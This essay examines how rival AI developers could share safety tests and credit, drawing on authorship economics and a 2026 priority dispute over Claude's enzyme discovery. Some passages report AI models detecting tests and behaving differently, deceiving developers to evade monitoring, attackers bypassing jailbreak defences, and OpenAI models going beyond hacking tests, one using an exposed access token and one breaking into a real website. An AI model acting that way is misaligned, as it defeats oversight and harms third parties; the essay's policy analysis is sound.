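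Governments have found it easier to test together. The American and British AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*) jointly examined o1 before OpenAI released it in December 2024. Neither institute sold models, so neither had a commercial reason to prefer one way of scoring it. After the cross-evaluation, OpenAI wanted standardisation and mentioned the same two bodies, the American one by then renamed, as valuable sources of it.

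In some areas, technical methods are further along than agreements between developers. Casper and Mindermann write that methods for dealing with AI-generated child abuse images are comparatively mature, and that the main constraints are standardisation, adoption and making safeguards hard to remove. Developers seem to have little reason to want a lead over their competitors here, so the slow adoption suggests that rivalry isn't the only obstacle.

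Definitions of an AI incident differ. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published one in 2024 that requires actual harm, with "hazard" as the term for an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a broader definition, which includes a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

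If a model did that and nobody was hurt, its developer would have to report an incident in California. The event would probably count as a hazard under the OECD's definition, but it would not be a serious incident under the European one. An industry database that mixed the three definitions would be useless for comparing companies. A company that monitors its models closely would also discover more deception than one that hardly monitors them, so a count of incidents could make the more careful company seem more dangerous. Developers therefore have a stake in how incidents are defined, and better communication won't change that. They would also have a stake in the benchmarks that the planned standards body might use to decide which models need testing.

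Casper and Mindermann argue that competitors share an interest in safety research. Their argument is plausible when developers are agreeing on a list of topics, but less plausible when they are agreeing on a score that customers will see or a threshold that could delay a product.

### Is it easier to share test code?

Developers can avoid some of these arguments by sharing the code for a test. Like Grinnell's rules for collectors, the code specifies how to do the work, so two companies can run it without agreeing on a theory of deception. It also sets details that a written definition leaves open, such as the exact prompts, how many attempts the model gets and what happens when it refuses.

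Developers and testers already share some software. In 2024, the British institute released Inspect, a free framework for writing and running tests on AI models. METR later switched to Inspect from its own system, and Anthropic used it to build Petri, an automated tool for finding bad behaviour. Anthropic released Petri in 2025, and anyone can run it on other companies' models. Inspect has been adopted more widely than any common definition of alignment, probably because a company can use the software without accepting anyone else's standard of what is safe.

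But code still contains definitions. Whoever writes the grading code decides for everyone whether a refusal counts as a success, a failure or something else, and that choice may be harder to notice in a long program than in a sentence. Once a test is public, developers can train their models to pass it, which is why MLCommons keeps some of its prompts secret. Casper and Mindermann also warn that some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. If every developer used the same test, a model that learned to recognise it could mislead all of them.

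Developers who share code also share its bugs. The mathematicians found the error in their program because the physicists had got a different number by a different method. If both groups had run the same program, they would have agreed on 2,682,549,425 and might have gone on believing it. So developers may do better to share the questions and the format of the results, but each write their own grader. Researchers could then investigate the specific cases where the graders disagree.

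They could also publish the models' answers along with the scores. In the example above, a reader could then calculate all four measures, so the companies' choice of measure would matter much less. Developers couldn't publish every answer, because some, such as those to questions about making a weapon, may be dangerous. For those tests, an outside body would have to hold and score the answers.

A regulator or standards body needs a single threshold, however many measures researchers publish. The companies could agree on one before anyone runs the test, when they are less sure who will benefit. But each would still have a fair idea of its own model's weaknesses, so it would be safer to let someone without a competing model make the final choice.

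## How do research teams share credit, and where does it go wrong?

The planning sessions in Wisconsin barely helped the medical teams agree about authorship. Agreement was difficult because a scientist's career depends heavily on published papers, and a paper with several authors rarely shows how much each of them did.

### Why it matters to be first

Under the priority rule, the first person or team to make a discovery gets the credit for it. A team that reaches the same result a month later may get almost nothing, even if its work is just as good. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists fight over priority because recognition from other scientists is their main reward for original work.

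*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) argues that giving credit only to the first team to make a discovery spreads researchers across different lines of work so that society benefits as much as possible. Society gains little when a second team makes the same discovery. If many groups are already trying one approach to a vaccine, for example, a newcomer has little chance of finishing first and may do better to try another.

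The priority rule settles which team gets the credit, but the team's members still have to divide it. According to the National Academies, universities have traditionally judged academics by individual achievements such as first-author papers, citation counts and grants. These affect who gets hired and given tenure (a permanent post), but several years on a large joint project may earn an academic little more than a place in the middle of a long author list.

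### Author order and contributor statements

In biomedical research, the first author usually did most of the work and wrote the first draft, while the last author supervised. Some other fields rank authors by how much they contributed. Two people who contributed equally can add a note saying so, although one of them still has to appear first. Economists usually list authors alphabetically, and readers assume that everyone did the same amount. A biologist who didn't know this might think that the last author on an economics paper had supervised it.

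The US Office of Research Integrity advises ordering authors by the importance of their contributions. It concedes that this is hard to establish in fields such as genomics, where one paper may have dozens or even thousands of authors.

Fields also disagree about who should be an author. A committee of medical journal editors requires authors to contribute to both the research and the writing, approve the final version and accept responsibility for it. Under that rule, someone who spent two years building an instrument but wrote nothing might not qualify. Laboratories have traditionally left technicians off their papers, but researchers sometimes give authorship to a senior colleague who supplied only money or laboratory space.

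A published contributor statement can make credit clearer by listing what each author did. Many journals now use the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), a set of 14 roles that includes conceptualization and funding acquisition. It dates from 2015 and became an American national standard in 2022. Readers can learn from it that one author had the idea and another wrote the software, but usually not how long the software took to write.

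Very large teams sometimes publish under a group name, which avoids arguments about the order of names. But databases may then fail to link the paper to individual members' citation records, which gives members less reason to contribute. It can also be unclear who is responsible if the paper turns out to be wrong.

### Thousands of authors in alphabetical order

Particle physicists have mostly stopped using the author list to divide credit. By tradition, they list everyone in a collaboration as an author of every paper, in alphabetical order. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had 5,154 authors. Grim's *Credit where credit is due* gives the example of CDF, an experiment with 602 authors at the Fermilab laboratory near Chicago. Timo Aaltonen, a Finnish graduate student, came first on its list, so almost all its papers were credited to "T. Aaltonen et al."

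The tradition rewards people for building equipment as well as for analysing data. This matters because the equipment can take longer to build than a young academic has to earn tenure. Work on the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, began in 1995, but in the mid-2000s physicists still did not expect new data until 2008. Someone who worked only on detectors during those years had no discoveries to publish.

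To get on the author list of ATLAS, one of the collider's two main experiments, newcomers need signatures from leaders of the experiment and of their own institute, partly to confirm that they have done some service work, such as helping to build the detector. This stops people from joining just in time for the more glamorous work. In some cases, service by a colleague at the same institute is enough. In interviews in 2004, many senior physicists said they were spending the last years of their careers on ATLAS so that younger colleagues could publish once the data arrived.

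But universities hire and promote individuals, so a list of everyone is of little use to them. The same interviews, with 32 people from ATLAS and its sister experiment CMS, suggested that employers had to use informal channels to find out who had done good work. Grim's account gives examples. Rob Roser, who spoke for CDF, said that recommendations get a candidate an interview. Gregor Herten, a physicist at Freiburg University, recalled that when he tried to promote a young colleague, the university had to rely on his word. At Duke University, a particle physicist applying for tenure might have 200 papers, so the department's chair asked applicants to pick 10 in which they had played a primary role.

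A system designed to give everyone equal formal credit has made private opinions more important. This probably works well for young physicists whose supervisors are well known and generous, and less well for the rest.

A working group of the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics proposed changes including clearer authorship rules, public records of who did what, more individual prizes and an optional two-level author list that would put the main contributors first. Few people objected to clearer rules. The records were harder to create, because the older experiments had not tracked individual contributions and could not easily reconstruct them.

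The two-level list met more resistance. The deputy head of ATLAS thought it would be "incredibly unfair" to put the people who did the final analysis ahead of those who had spent a decade building the detector. David Saxon, who spoke for the ZEUS experiment in Hamburg, feared that singling people out would make them compete and stop sharing information. If that can happen among physicists who share one detector, competing AI developers also have reason to be careful about ranking contributions.

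The Belle experiment in Japan found a compromise in which members have to ask to be on each paper, and those who did the main work can be listed first if nobody objects. Belle published two or three papers a month, and Kay Kinoshita, a member, signed about two-thirds of them. Tim Gershon, who also worked on Belle, thought the rule had led people to discuss the latest results more. But reading a paper before signing it is much less work than doing the research.

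### Who loses out?

In a 2006 survey at BaBar, a particle physics experiment in California, 58 percent of the 235 members who responded wanted to change the alphabetical author list in some way, and 73 percent of the 48 graduate students who responded were unhappy with it. Even if all the unhappy students wanted a change, so did about 54 percent of the other respondents. These figures don't show how many people had quarrelled over authorship, and members with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

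Some researchers don't know the rules on authorship. In *The Authorship List in Science*, Tarnow (1999) surveyed postdoctoral physicists, who have recently finished their doctorates and usually work under a senior scientist. Few knew of their professional society's ethical statement on authorship, and it is hard to challenge a supervisor's decision without knowing that it breaks a rule.

Readers can also give credit to the wrong people. In 1968 Merton named one such bias the Matthew effect, after the passage in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have plenty. If a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, readers tend to remember it as the famous scientist's work.

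The economist Gilles Duranton described how employers judge joint papers in an interview with the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank. He thought a junior economist would get more credit for a joint paper after publishing two great papers alone, and less for joining a famous person's existing research programme. This is one experienced person's impression, not a measurement. A famous co-author can also help, since a department may take the partnership as a sign of talent, and the connection may bring job offers that the junior person can use to negotiate a raise.

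Listing authors alphabetically also biases who gets credit. In economics, where this is the usual practice, people whose surnames come early in the alphabet are more likely to get tenure at the top ten departments and to win a Nobel Prize. In psychology, where authors are listed in order of contribution, surnames make no difference to promotion. This contrast is hard to explain unless readers give extra credit to the first author, even when they should know that the order doesn't reflect contribution.

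Women may also get less credit than men for joint work. In *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work*, Heather Sarsons and her co-authors used economists' CVs to compare how joint papers affected men's and women's chances of tenure. Men's chances were about the same whether they wrote alone or with others, but women were less likely to get tenure the more they co-authored. The researchers found no sign that women chose more senior or more able partners, or that they turned to joint work after a slow start. The CVs could not show whether women had contributed less to the papers they wrote with men, so the researchers also ran two experiments, which supported evaluator bias as the explanation. Evaluators seem to rely on assumptions when they don't know who did what.

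Shared authorship also makes it hard to assign blame. In a famous American case, an investigation accused one of the Nobel laureate David Baltimore's co-authors of fabricating data. Baltimore stood by the paper and had to resign as president of Rockefeller University as the controversy grew. An expert panel later cleared the co-author. If the paper had stated what each author did, people might have had less reason to question Baltimore's own integrity.

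### Why people do less when they share the reward

Unclear credit can affect how hard people work as well as how fairly they are treated. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies teams in which outsiders can see what the group produces but not what each member did. Economists call the temptation to do less when nobody can tell "moral hazard".

Suppose that a team's output is the sum of its members' efforts, and that an effort of e costs the person making it

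e²/2

The cost is in time and energy, so the first hour is easy and the twelfth is painful. A member who receives a share s of the output gets s from each extra unit of effort, while the next unit costs e. It makes sense to keep going until the two are equal, so each member chooses

e = s

Four members with a quarter share each therefore make an effort of 0.25. Together they produce 1 unit at a total cost of 4 × 0.25²/2, or 0.125, which leaves a surplus of 0.875. But each extra unit of effort adds a full unit to the team's output, so the team would do best if every member worked until e = 1. They would then produce 4 units at a cost of 2, for a surplus of 2. The team gets less than half of the possible surplus, even though each member chose the effort that was best for them given their share.

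The problem gets worse as the team grows, if the members always split the output equally.

| Members | Effort per member | Surplus | Best possible surplus | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 2 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 5 | 19% |

The four members can't solve this by promising to work harder. If each puts in an effort of 1, each gets a net benefit of 0.5. If one member secretly cuts back to 0.25, that member gets 0.78 and each of the other three gets 0.31. Firms in a joint research programme face the same temptation when they can secretly spend less than they agreed to.

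Dividing the output differently won't help either. Border (2004) sets out the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*. To keep someone working at the best level, the team has to make that person lose a dollar for every dollar of output lost through their slacking. But nobody can see who slacked, so all four members have to lose a dollar. The team would then pay out four dollars less when its output had fallen by only one, which is impossible if it always divides exactly what it produces.

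The team can discourage slacking by agreeing not to divide all of its output. Suppose each of the four members receives 0.75 if output reaches 4, and nothing if it falls short. The required effort costs each member 0.5, so each gains 0.25 by doing their part if the others do theirs, and nothing by slacking. Payments total 3, and the fourth unit goes to someone outside the team. Holmstrom thought this gave firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships, because an owner can keep what the workers don't receive. The scheme is fragile, though, because a member who expects the others to do nothing is better off doing nothing too.

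Holmstrom's solution also assumes that people don't mind risk. Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that the solution can fail when people are risk-averse, and that a team that divides all its output among its members can sometimes still get the best effort. One way is a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one when output is low, though a research group seems unlikely to sign one.

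### Credit doesn't have to add up to one

Scientists partly escape the problem because the credit they share, unlike a sum of money, isn't fixed. When four people write a paper, readers can give each of them half of a single author's credit. The credit then adds up to twice what a single author would get, and the extra doesn't have to come from anyone else. When each author's share, s, is one half, each makes an effort of 0.5. The team then produces 2 units at a cost of 0.5, and its surplus rises from 0.875 to 1.5.

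Sharing credit can improve every author's reputation, but not every benefit of a better reputation can be shared. Four authors can all become better known, but only one of them can get a particular job. If every team's credit doubled, hiring committees would probably start to give joint papers less weight. A company that gives a rival half of its sales revenue keeps only the other half, so rival developers can't share revenue the way authors share credit.

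Generous credit also has a drawback that the effort model leaves out. If four economists who could each write one paper alone work together instead, meetings and disagreements might take up so much time that they finish only three papers, with all four names on each. Whether the economists mind depends on how much credit readers give each coauthor.

| Credit per author on a four-author paper | Credit per person working alone | Credit per person working together |
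|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1 | 0.75 |
| One half | 1 | 1.5 |
| Full | 1 | 3 |

The economist Stan Liebowitz, who was not against co-authorship, argued in *econ coauthorship update* (2013) that people would pick the right number of co-authors only if each of a paper's n equal authors got 1/n of the credit. Suppose four researchers would produce less as a team than they would separately. With a quarter of the credit each, they would sensibly work alone, but with half or full credit each, they would choose the team. Joshua Gans and Fiona Murray similarly suggest in NBER's *Scientific Teamwork* that science may have to limit credit to avoid distorting the choice between working together and working apart.

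A single credit rule can't easily encourage both hard work and the right choice of teams. Giving every member full credit (s = 1) produces the best effort once a team exists, but it also encourages teams that should never have formed. Credit of 1/n removes that distortion but brings back the weak incentive to work.

### How much credit do co-authors really get?

Researchers disagree on whether the credit for a joint paper adds up to one. Sauer studied the salaries of academic economists in 1988 and estimated that each author of a paper with n authors got about 1/n of the return from a paper written alone. If that is right, credit adds up to one, at least in pay, and a team of four is back at 0.875. Liebowitz, by contrast, had evidence that economists were far more likely to receive full credit than 1/n.

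Both could be right. They were writing 25 years apart, and universities may have become more generous as joint papers became normal. Salaries may also follow different rules from reputation or promotion, because a department has a limited budget for raises but no limit on how many people it can admire. Some common measures don't divide credit among coauthors. The standard h-index, for example, counts a paper in full for every author. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.

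Bikard, Murray and Gans (2015), in *Exploring Tradeoffs in the Organization of Scientific Work*, followed 661 faculty members at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology over 30 years and used their choices about when to collaborate to infer how much credit they expected. Other researchers have since cited the study in discussing a "collaboration credit premium," in which coauthors' shares of credit sum to more than 100 percent. Inferring credit from behaviour captures rewards that salaries miss. But scientists may also collaborate because they like the company or need someone else's equipment, and they may be wrong about how much credit they will get.

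People could have good reasons to work together even if each of a paper's n authors got exactly 1/n of the credit, so the growth of co-authorship doesn't show that they get more. Suppose a journal accepts half of the papers it receives. An economist who submits one solo paper has a 50 percent chance of getting nothing. With a quarter share in each of four papers, the expected credit is the same, but the chance of getting nothing falls to one in 16. Sauer also found that better papers brought substantially higher pay, so a quarter of an excellent paper could be worth more than the whole of a mediocre one.

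It is therefore possible, but not established, that four authors would each get half the credit. The evidence that each of n authors gets more than 1/n of the credit is reasonably good for reputation and weaker for money. Most of it comes from economics, where readers can learn least from the author list about who did what. If readers divided the credit for the 2015 Higgs paper equally, each author would get about 0.02 percent and, under the effort model, would do almost nothing. Particle physicists do a great deal of work, so they must also care about the results themselves or about what their colleagues know of their work.

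### Making each person's work visible

The effort problem disappears if outsiders can see what each person did. Each author can then get credit for only their own effort. An extra unit of effort brings a full unit of credit, so each author puts in an effort of 1, and the team of four reaches the best possible surplus of 2. The credit also adds up to exactly what the team produced, so nobody gains by joining a team that wastes time.

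Contributor statements work much less well in practice than in theory. Authors write their own, often after the work is finished, and the most powerful person on the team may have the last word. Several people can claim to have had the same idea. Statements could even weaken a team if members avoided useful work that had no category, such as settling a quarrel between colleagues.

The National Academies' 2025 committee recommended that university departments deciding on tenure count different authorship roles, papers in interdisciplinary journals and work that helps a team function. Candidates could write a short account of what they did on each project. The University of Southern California already gives guidance on using such statements, along with letters from outside experts, to establish a person's part in joint work. The committee also wants journals to adopt clear policies on authorship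 and credit, which could include ways of handling disputes. Scholarly societies could give some of their prizes to teams.

Researchers can also get credit for things other than papers. Aligning Science Across Parkinson's, an international research programme on Parkinson's disease, requires its members to share their data, code and materials with permanent identifiers. Someone who made a useful dataset can then get credit when another group uses it, whether or not they are listed as an author. Many members didn't know how to share their work this way at first, so the programme had to train them and check manuscripts before submission.

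The National Academies acknowledge that there is limited research on which kinds of institutional support work best. One department also can't do much alone, because a young scientist who expects to move has to think about the next employer, which may still count first-author papers.

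## What happens to credit when the authors work for rival companies?

A company loses more by sharing credit than its employees do, because rival companies can't share customers the way co-authors share a reputation.

### Who wants the credit?

Researchers at a developer want jobs and standing in their field. They often change employers, and a published paper shows a future employer what they can do, while secret work may count for little outside the company.

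Each company wants customers to trust its products and regulators to believe it takes safety seriously. It can get most of that from having its name on the paper, and it probably doesn't care what order its staff are listed in. An academic partner cares a great deal about the author list, because tenure and grants can depend on it.

These differences make some trades easy. A developer can let a university researcher be first author and lose almost nothing, as long as its own part is visible. Two developers have less to trade, since both want to look like the safer company to the same customers. Their researchers may be happy to write together, but their employers decide how much time they can spend on it.

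### Adding rivalry to the effort model

In the effort model, an effort of e reduces a member's payoff by e²/2, so a member who gets credit c for each unit the team produces makes an effort of c. Suppose the members are two companies, and each counts its rival's credit as a loss to itself at a rate r. If r is 0.5, two units of credit for the rival are as bad for a company as losing one unit of its own.

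Both companies get the same credit, so each extra unit of output is worth c to a company, minus rc for what its rival gains. If Y is their combined effort, each company's net benefit is

c(1 − r)Y − e²/2

This is largest when

e = c(1 − r)

With c = 0.8 and r = 0.5, effort falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The table also gives the surplus, which can be at most 1 for two companies.

| Rivalry, r | Effort per company | Combined output | Surplus |
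|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are only illustrative, because the real value of r is unknown and probably depends on the audience. It could be close to 1 when customers compare two chatbots, but much lower with regulators, who can think well of both companies. If a project made the public trust the whole industry more, r could be negative. At −0.25, each company would make an effort of 1, which is the best possible.

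Adding a third company makes the problem worse. If each company minds both rivals' credit at a rate of r = 0.5, the two losses cancel out its own gain and nobody does anything. This result is too pessimistic, because a company with more competitors would probably mind each one's credit less. The model may also partly explain why developers so often write papers with outside groups. OpenAI loses no customers when Apollo Research looks good, so r is roughly zero.

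### How papers by rivals have split the credit

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, divided credit among its 41 authors in a way that suited rivals well. The two equal first authors, who were also the contacts for readers, came from the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo, neither of which sells models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had one of the three equal senior authors, who were listed last. The other 36 were in alphabetical order.

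Google DeepMind had 11 authors, OpenAI six and Anthropic five, so dividing the senior positions by headcount would have given a different result. Other researchers will usually cite the paper by its first author, who worked for the British government, so the short citation won't name a developer's employee. The first authors may have done most of the work, in which case this neutrality was unplanned.

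Korbak and colleagues also listed four "expert endorsers," including people at Anthropic and at two newer developers, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. This let well-known researchers endorse the paper without claiming to have written it. The authors stated in a note that their views were not necessarily those of their institutions, so the companies could benefit from appearing on the paper without promising to follow its advice.

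Rivals have also published experiments together, even though experiments, unlike position papers, produce results they could fight over. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested how easily attackers could get past published defences against jailbreaks and similar tricks. The first three of the 14 authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in that order. Nasr and Carlini already knew how each other worked because they had been colleagues at Google DeepMind. The subject also helped, because they could study other people's defences without revealing secrets or ranking their employers' products.

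### Two reports instead of one

OpenAI and Anthropic published separate reports on their 2025 cross-evaluation, so they did not have to decide how to share credit or whose name came first. Each company took responsibility for its own tests and could describe the other's weaknesses in its own words. In a joint paper, both companies would have had to approve every criticism.

In the model, this arrangement gives each company full credit for its own report and none for its rival's, so each makes an effort of 1. But the model just adds the two efforts together, so it leaves out anything the companies could only have learned by combining their work. Readers of the two reports had to reconcile the different tests themselves. Nobody was responsible for explaining why an AI model did well in one company's scenarios and badly in the other's, or would have got credit for doing so.

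### A dispute over who was first

Groups that publish separately can still dispute who made a discovery, particularly when one uses another's AI model in its research. This happened in biology in the autumn of 2026.

On September 23, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. About 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases. They picked out an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria, a partner gene, and a long row of repeated DNA. The repeats look somewhat like those in CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. As of October, nobody knew what the new system did.

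Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched it, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The team had studied the enzymes, which are carried by unusually large viruses, for four years without publishing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Mestre: "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago." The team had regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that the company had trained later models on that material.

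Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) recounts that Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" in an interview with CNN. But he did not allege that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and said he could not prove it. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the words "autonomous discovery" implied.

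Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system. It said that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts and that the company's molecular biology team had no access to them. It acknowledged that other scientists had already identified the enzyme, so its claim was about the repeats and the partner gene.

The company's manuscript, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, offers some evidence that the agents didn't need Mestre's drafts to find the odd repeats. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats. They also report tracing this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

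Both sides could be telling the truth. Several groups may have seen the same pattern in public databases, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that "many of us know about these systems." Under the priority rule, Anthropic has the stronger formal claim because it published first. Mestre's drafts might show that his team knew about the repeats earlier, but not that Anthropic learned anything from those drafts. Anthropic would also find it hard to prove that it hadn't, because outsiders cannot inspect everything that went into Claude's training.

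Mestre said he would stop using Claude. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that a mathematician had similarly complained that OpenAI's models used some of his work without credit.

A safety researcher at a university could easily end up in Mestre's position. Suppose she uses a developer's model to write code for a new test of deception, and the developer publishes a similar test before she does. The developer may have had the idea independently, but she has no good way to find out. Two rival developers would have the same problem if their staff used each other's models.

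A contract could forbid the developer to train on a partner's material or let its own researchers read it. The partner could also publish a hash of each draft, a short code calculated from the file. The code doesn't reveal the draft, but anyone who later receives the draft can check that it matches. This would prove that the draft existed when the hash was published, which would settle some disputes about priority. It wouldn't show whether the developer had seen the draft.

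### How should a paper credit AI agents?

The enzyme manuscript has six authors, including Yoon, and all of them work for Anthropic. Claude isn't an author, although the title attributes the discovery to AI agents. According to the announcement, the scientists were involved only in the first prompt and the laboratory work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude."

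According to Bot Mutiny, the manuscript explains that the agents ran the first search without human intervention and wrote reports for people to review. In a second phase, the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Describing the work this way lets readers judge each part separately, which is more useful than arguing about whether Claude made the discovery. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, for example, thought that such systems did "grunt work" well if experts directed them, according to Recul. He also pointed out that four of the manuscript's six authors were senior molecular biologists.

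Most journals don't allow AI to be listed as an author. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors ruled that chatbots cannot be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work, and it told authors to disclose any use of them. *Nature* and *Science* also barred AI authors that year. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, required disclosure for its 2026 meeting and held human authors responsible for anything a model wrote.

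Agents4Science, an experimental conference that Stanford researchers organised in October 2025, required an AI system to be the main author of each paper. Its most useful idea was probably a checklist on which people estimated how much of the work on the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing the AI had done. The answers ranged from almost entirely human to almost entirely AI.

A contributor statement could borrow from both approaches. For each task, it could list the model and version, what the model did and who checked its work. Every task would also need a person who is responsible for mistakes.

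When rival companies publish together, crediting an AI system also advertises the company that sells it. If a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic credited Claude with finding the main result, Anthropic could use the credit to win customers, and OpenAI would have good reason to object. But leaving Claude out would be misleading and would make the work harder to repeat. The authors could report Claude's role in the methods section, describe every company's models in the same way and keep product names out of the title.

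### Which credit rules carry over?

Alphabetical author lists work fairly well between companies because they don't rank anyone. They are worse for junior researchers, whose next employer can't tell what they did. A contributor statement would help those researchers, but competitors could add up the roles by company and argue about which company did more. It would be safer to describe each person's work in detail and not publish totals for each employer.

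Making someone from outside the companies first author is a good solution when that person did the most work. Otherwise, it would be unfair to a company researcher who had earned the place, and it would mislead readers about who did the work. Equal first authorship can work for two or three companies, but with ten, readers would learn almost nothing from it.

Separate credit for datasets and software may suit rivals best. If one developer writes a test and another builds the tool that runs it, each can publish its part under its own name, and other researchers can cite whichever they use. Each company then has a reason to do its part well, even if it doesn't want to help the other. Credit can't be separated this way for a finding that depends on everyone's data, such as a comparison of how several companies' models fail.

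The tenure reforms the National Academies recommend would help a university partner but make little difference to a developer's staff, whose managers decide on pay and promotion. For those staff to benefit, their managers would have to reward work on a joint paper, including any that made a competitor's model safer, and an author list can't guarantee that.

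## Who controls access to the models and the right to publish?

A university researcher can't earn credit for a study that a developer won't let her run or publish. Developers hold the models, the training data and most of the computing power, so their academic partners usually have little bargaining power. A rival developer has its own models and computers, but it also needs permission to examine the internals of another developer's models.

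### Why universities depend on developers

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and examine what happens inside it, so most leading developers keep theirs secret. Universities can download the weights of open models, but the companies that release them rarely publish the training data. Findings about an open model may not hold for a stronger closed one.

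Universities would struggle to train comparable models themselves. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues calculated in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) that four processors could train Pythia-1B, a small language model with about a billion weights, in 18 days. The computing needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the amount of training text, so a model with 100 times as many weights, trained on 100 times as much text, would need 10,000 times as much computing, or about 490 years on the same four processors. Studies of how training causes bad behaviour often need to compare several training runs.

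### What each kind of access allows

Outsiders can get anything from a customer's view of a model to the records of its training.

| Access | What researchers can study | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product answers | Whether the model refused or a filter around it stepped in |
| Interface with safeguards relaxed | What the model can do when nothing stops it | Why it behaves as it does |
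| The model's full written reasoning | Whether it failed at a task or chose not to do it | Whether the text reflects what happened inside |
| Weights and internal activity | Internal signs of lying, and abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out | How training produced them |
| Saved versions and data from a training run | When a behaviour appeared and what may have caused it | How the company uses and supervises the model |

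OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 cross-evaluation was mostly at the second level, while the study of o3 by OpenAI and Apollo Research needed the last.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also describes partial access to a model's internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer. A researcher who can only collect answers could ask 1,000 times and still have about a 90 percent chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never seeing it. With the probabilities, she could calculate the chance of that exact answer directly, though the model might express the same dangerous idea in many other ways.

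People who negotiate access need to be careful with the usual labels. "Black-box" access covers only a model's inputs and outputs, while "white-box" access includes its internals. Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box" for partial access to the internals, but in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has a deployed system's logs and instructions and no access to the internals. A university that accepted "grey-box access" without a definition might get access that is useless for its study. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers information such as source code, training data and the company's own test results.

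The length of access also matters. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat a test that went wrong. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version the evaluators never saw.

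### Why developers hold back

Some of the developers' reasons for restricting access are good. An outsider can use the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words to work out details of its design. A version without safeguards could help someone plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues also point out that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, which is a particular worry for rivals. The developer's staff also have to supervise outside researchers.

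In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) described two accidents during outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. In the first, the UK AI Security Institute had turned off some safeguards and allowed internet access so that the models would work more like real attackers. It found 19 cases of models going beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. In one of those two, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that the other developer's agent had left exposed online. The second accident happened at Irregular, a security testing company that had connected its test to the internet by mistake. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one.

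Accidents like these make it hard to dismiss security concerns as an excuse, but they are a better argument for secure test environments than for giving outsiders less access. The testers had failed to contain the models, and OpenAI didn't report that anyone had leaked its secrets. OpenAI said it would review how it approves internet access and weaker safeguards in outside tests.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the risks of outside access. Developers could let researchers examine a model while its weights stay on the company's servers, or give them temporary accounts and record what they do. The developer would still decide what outsiders see. A company can cite security to withhold something dangerous or something embarrassing, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

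### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 several developers promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why evaluators wanted this. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by testing the finished product. And a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had a stake in the argument.

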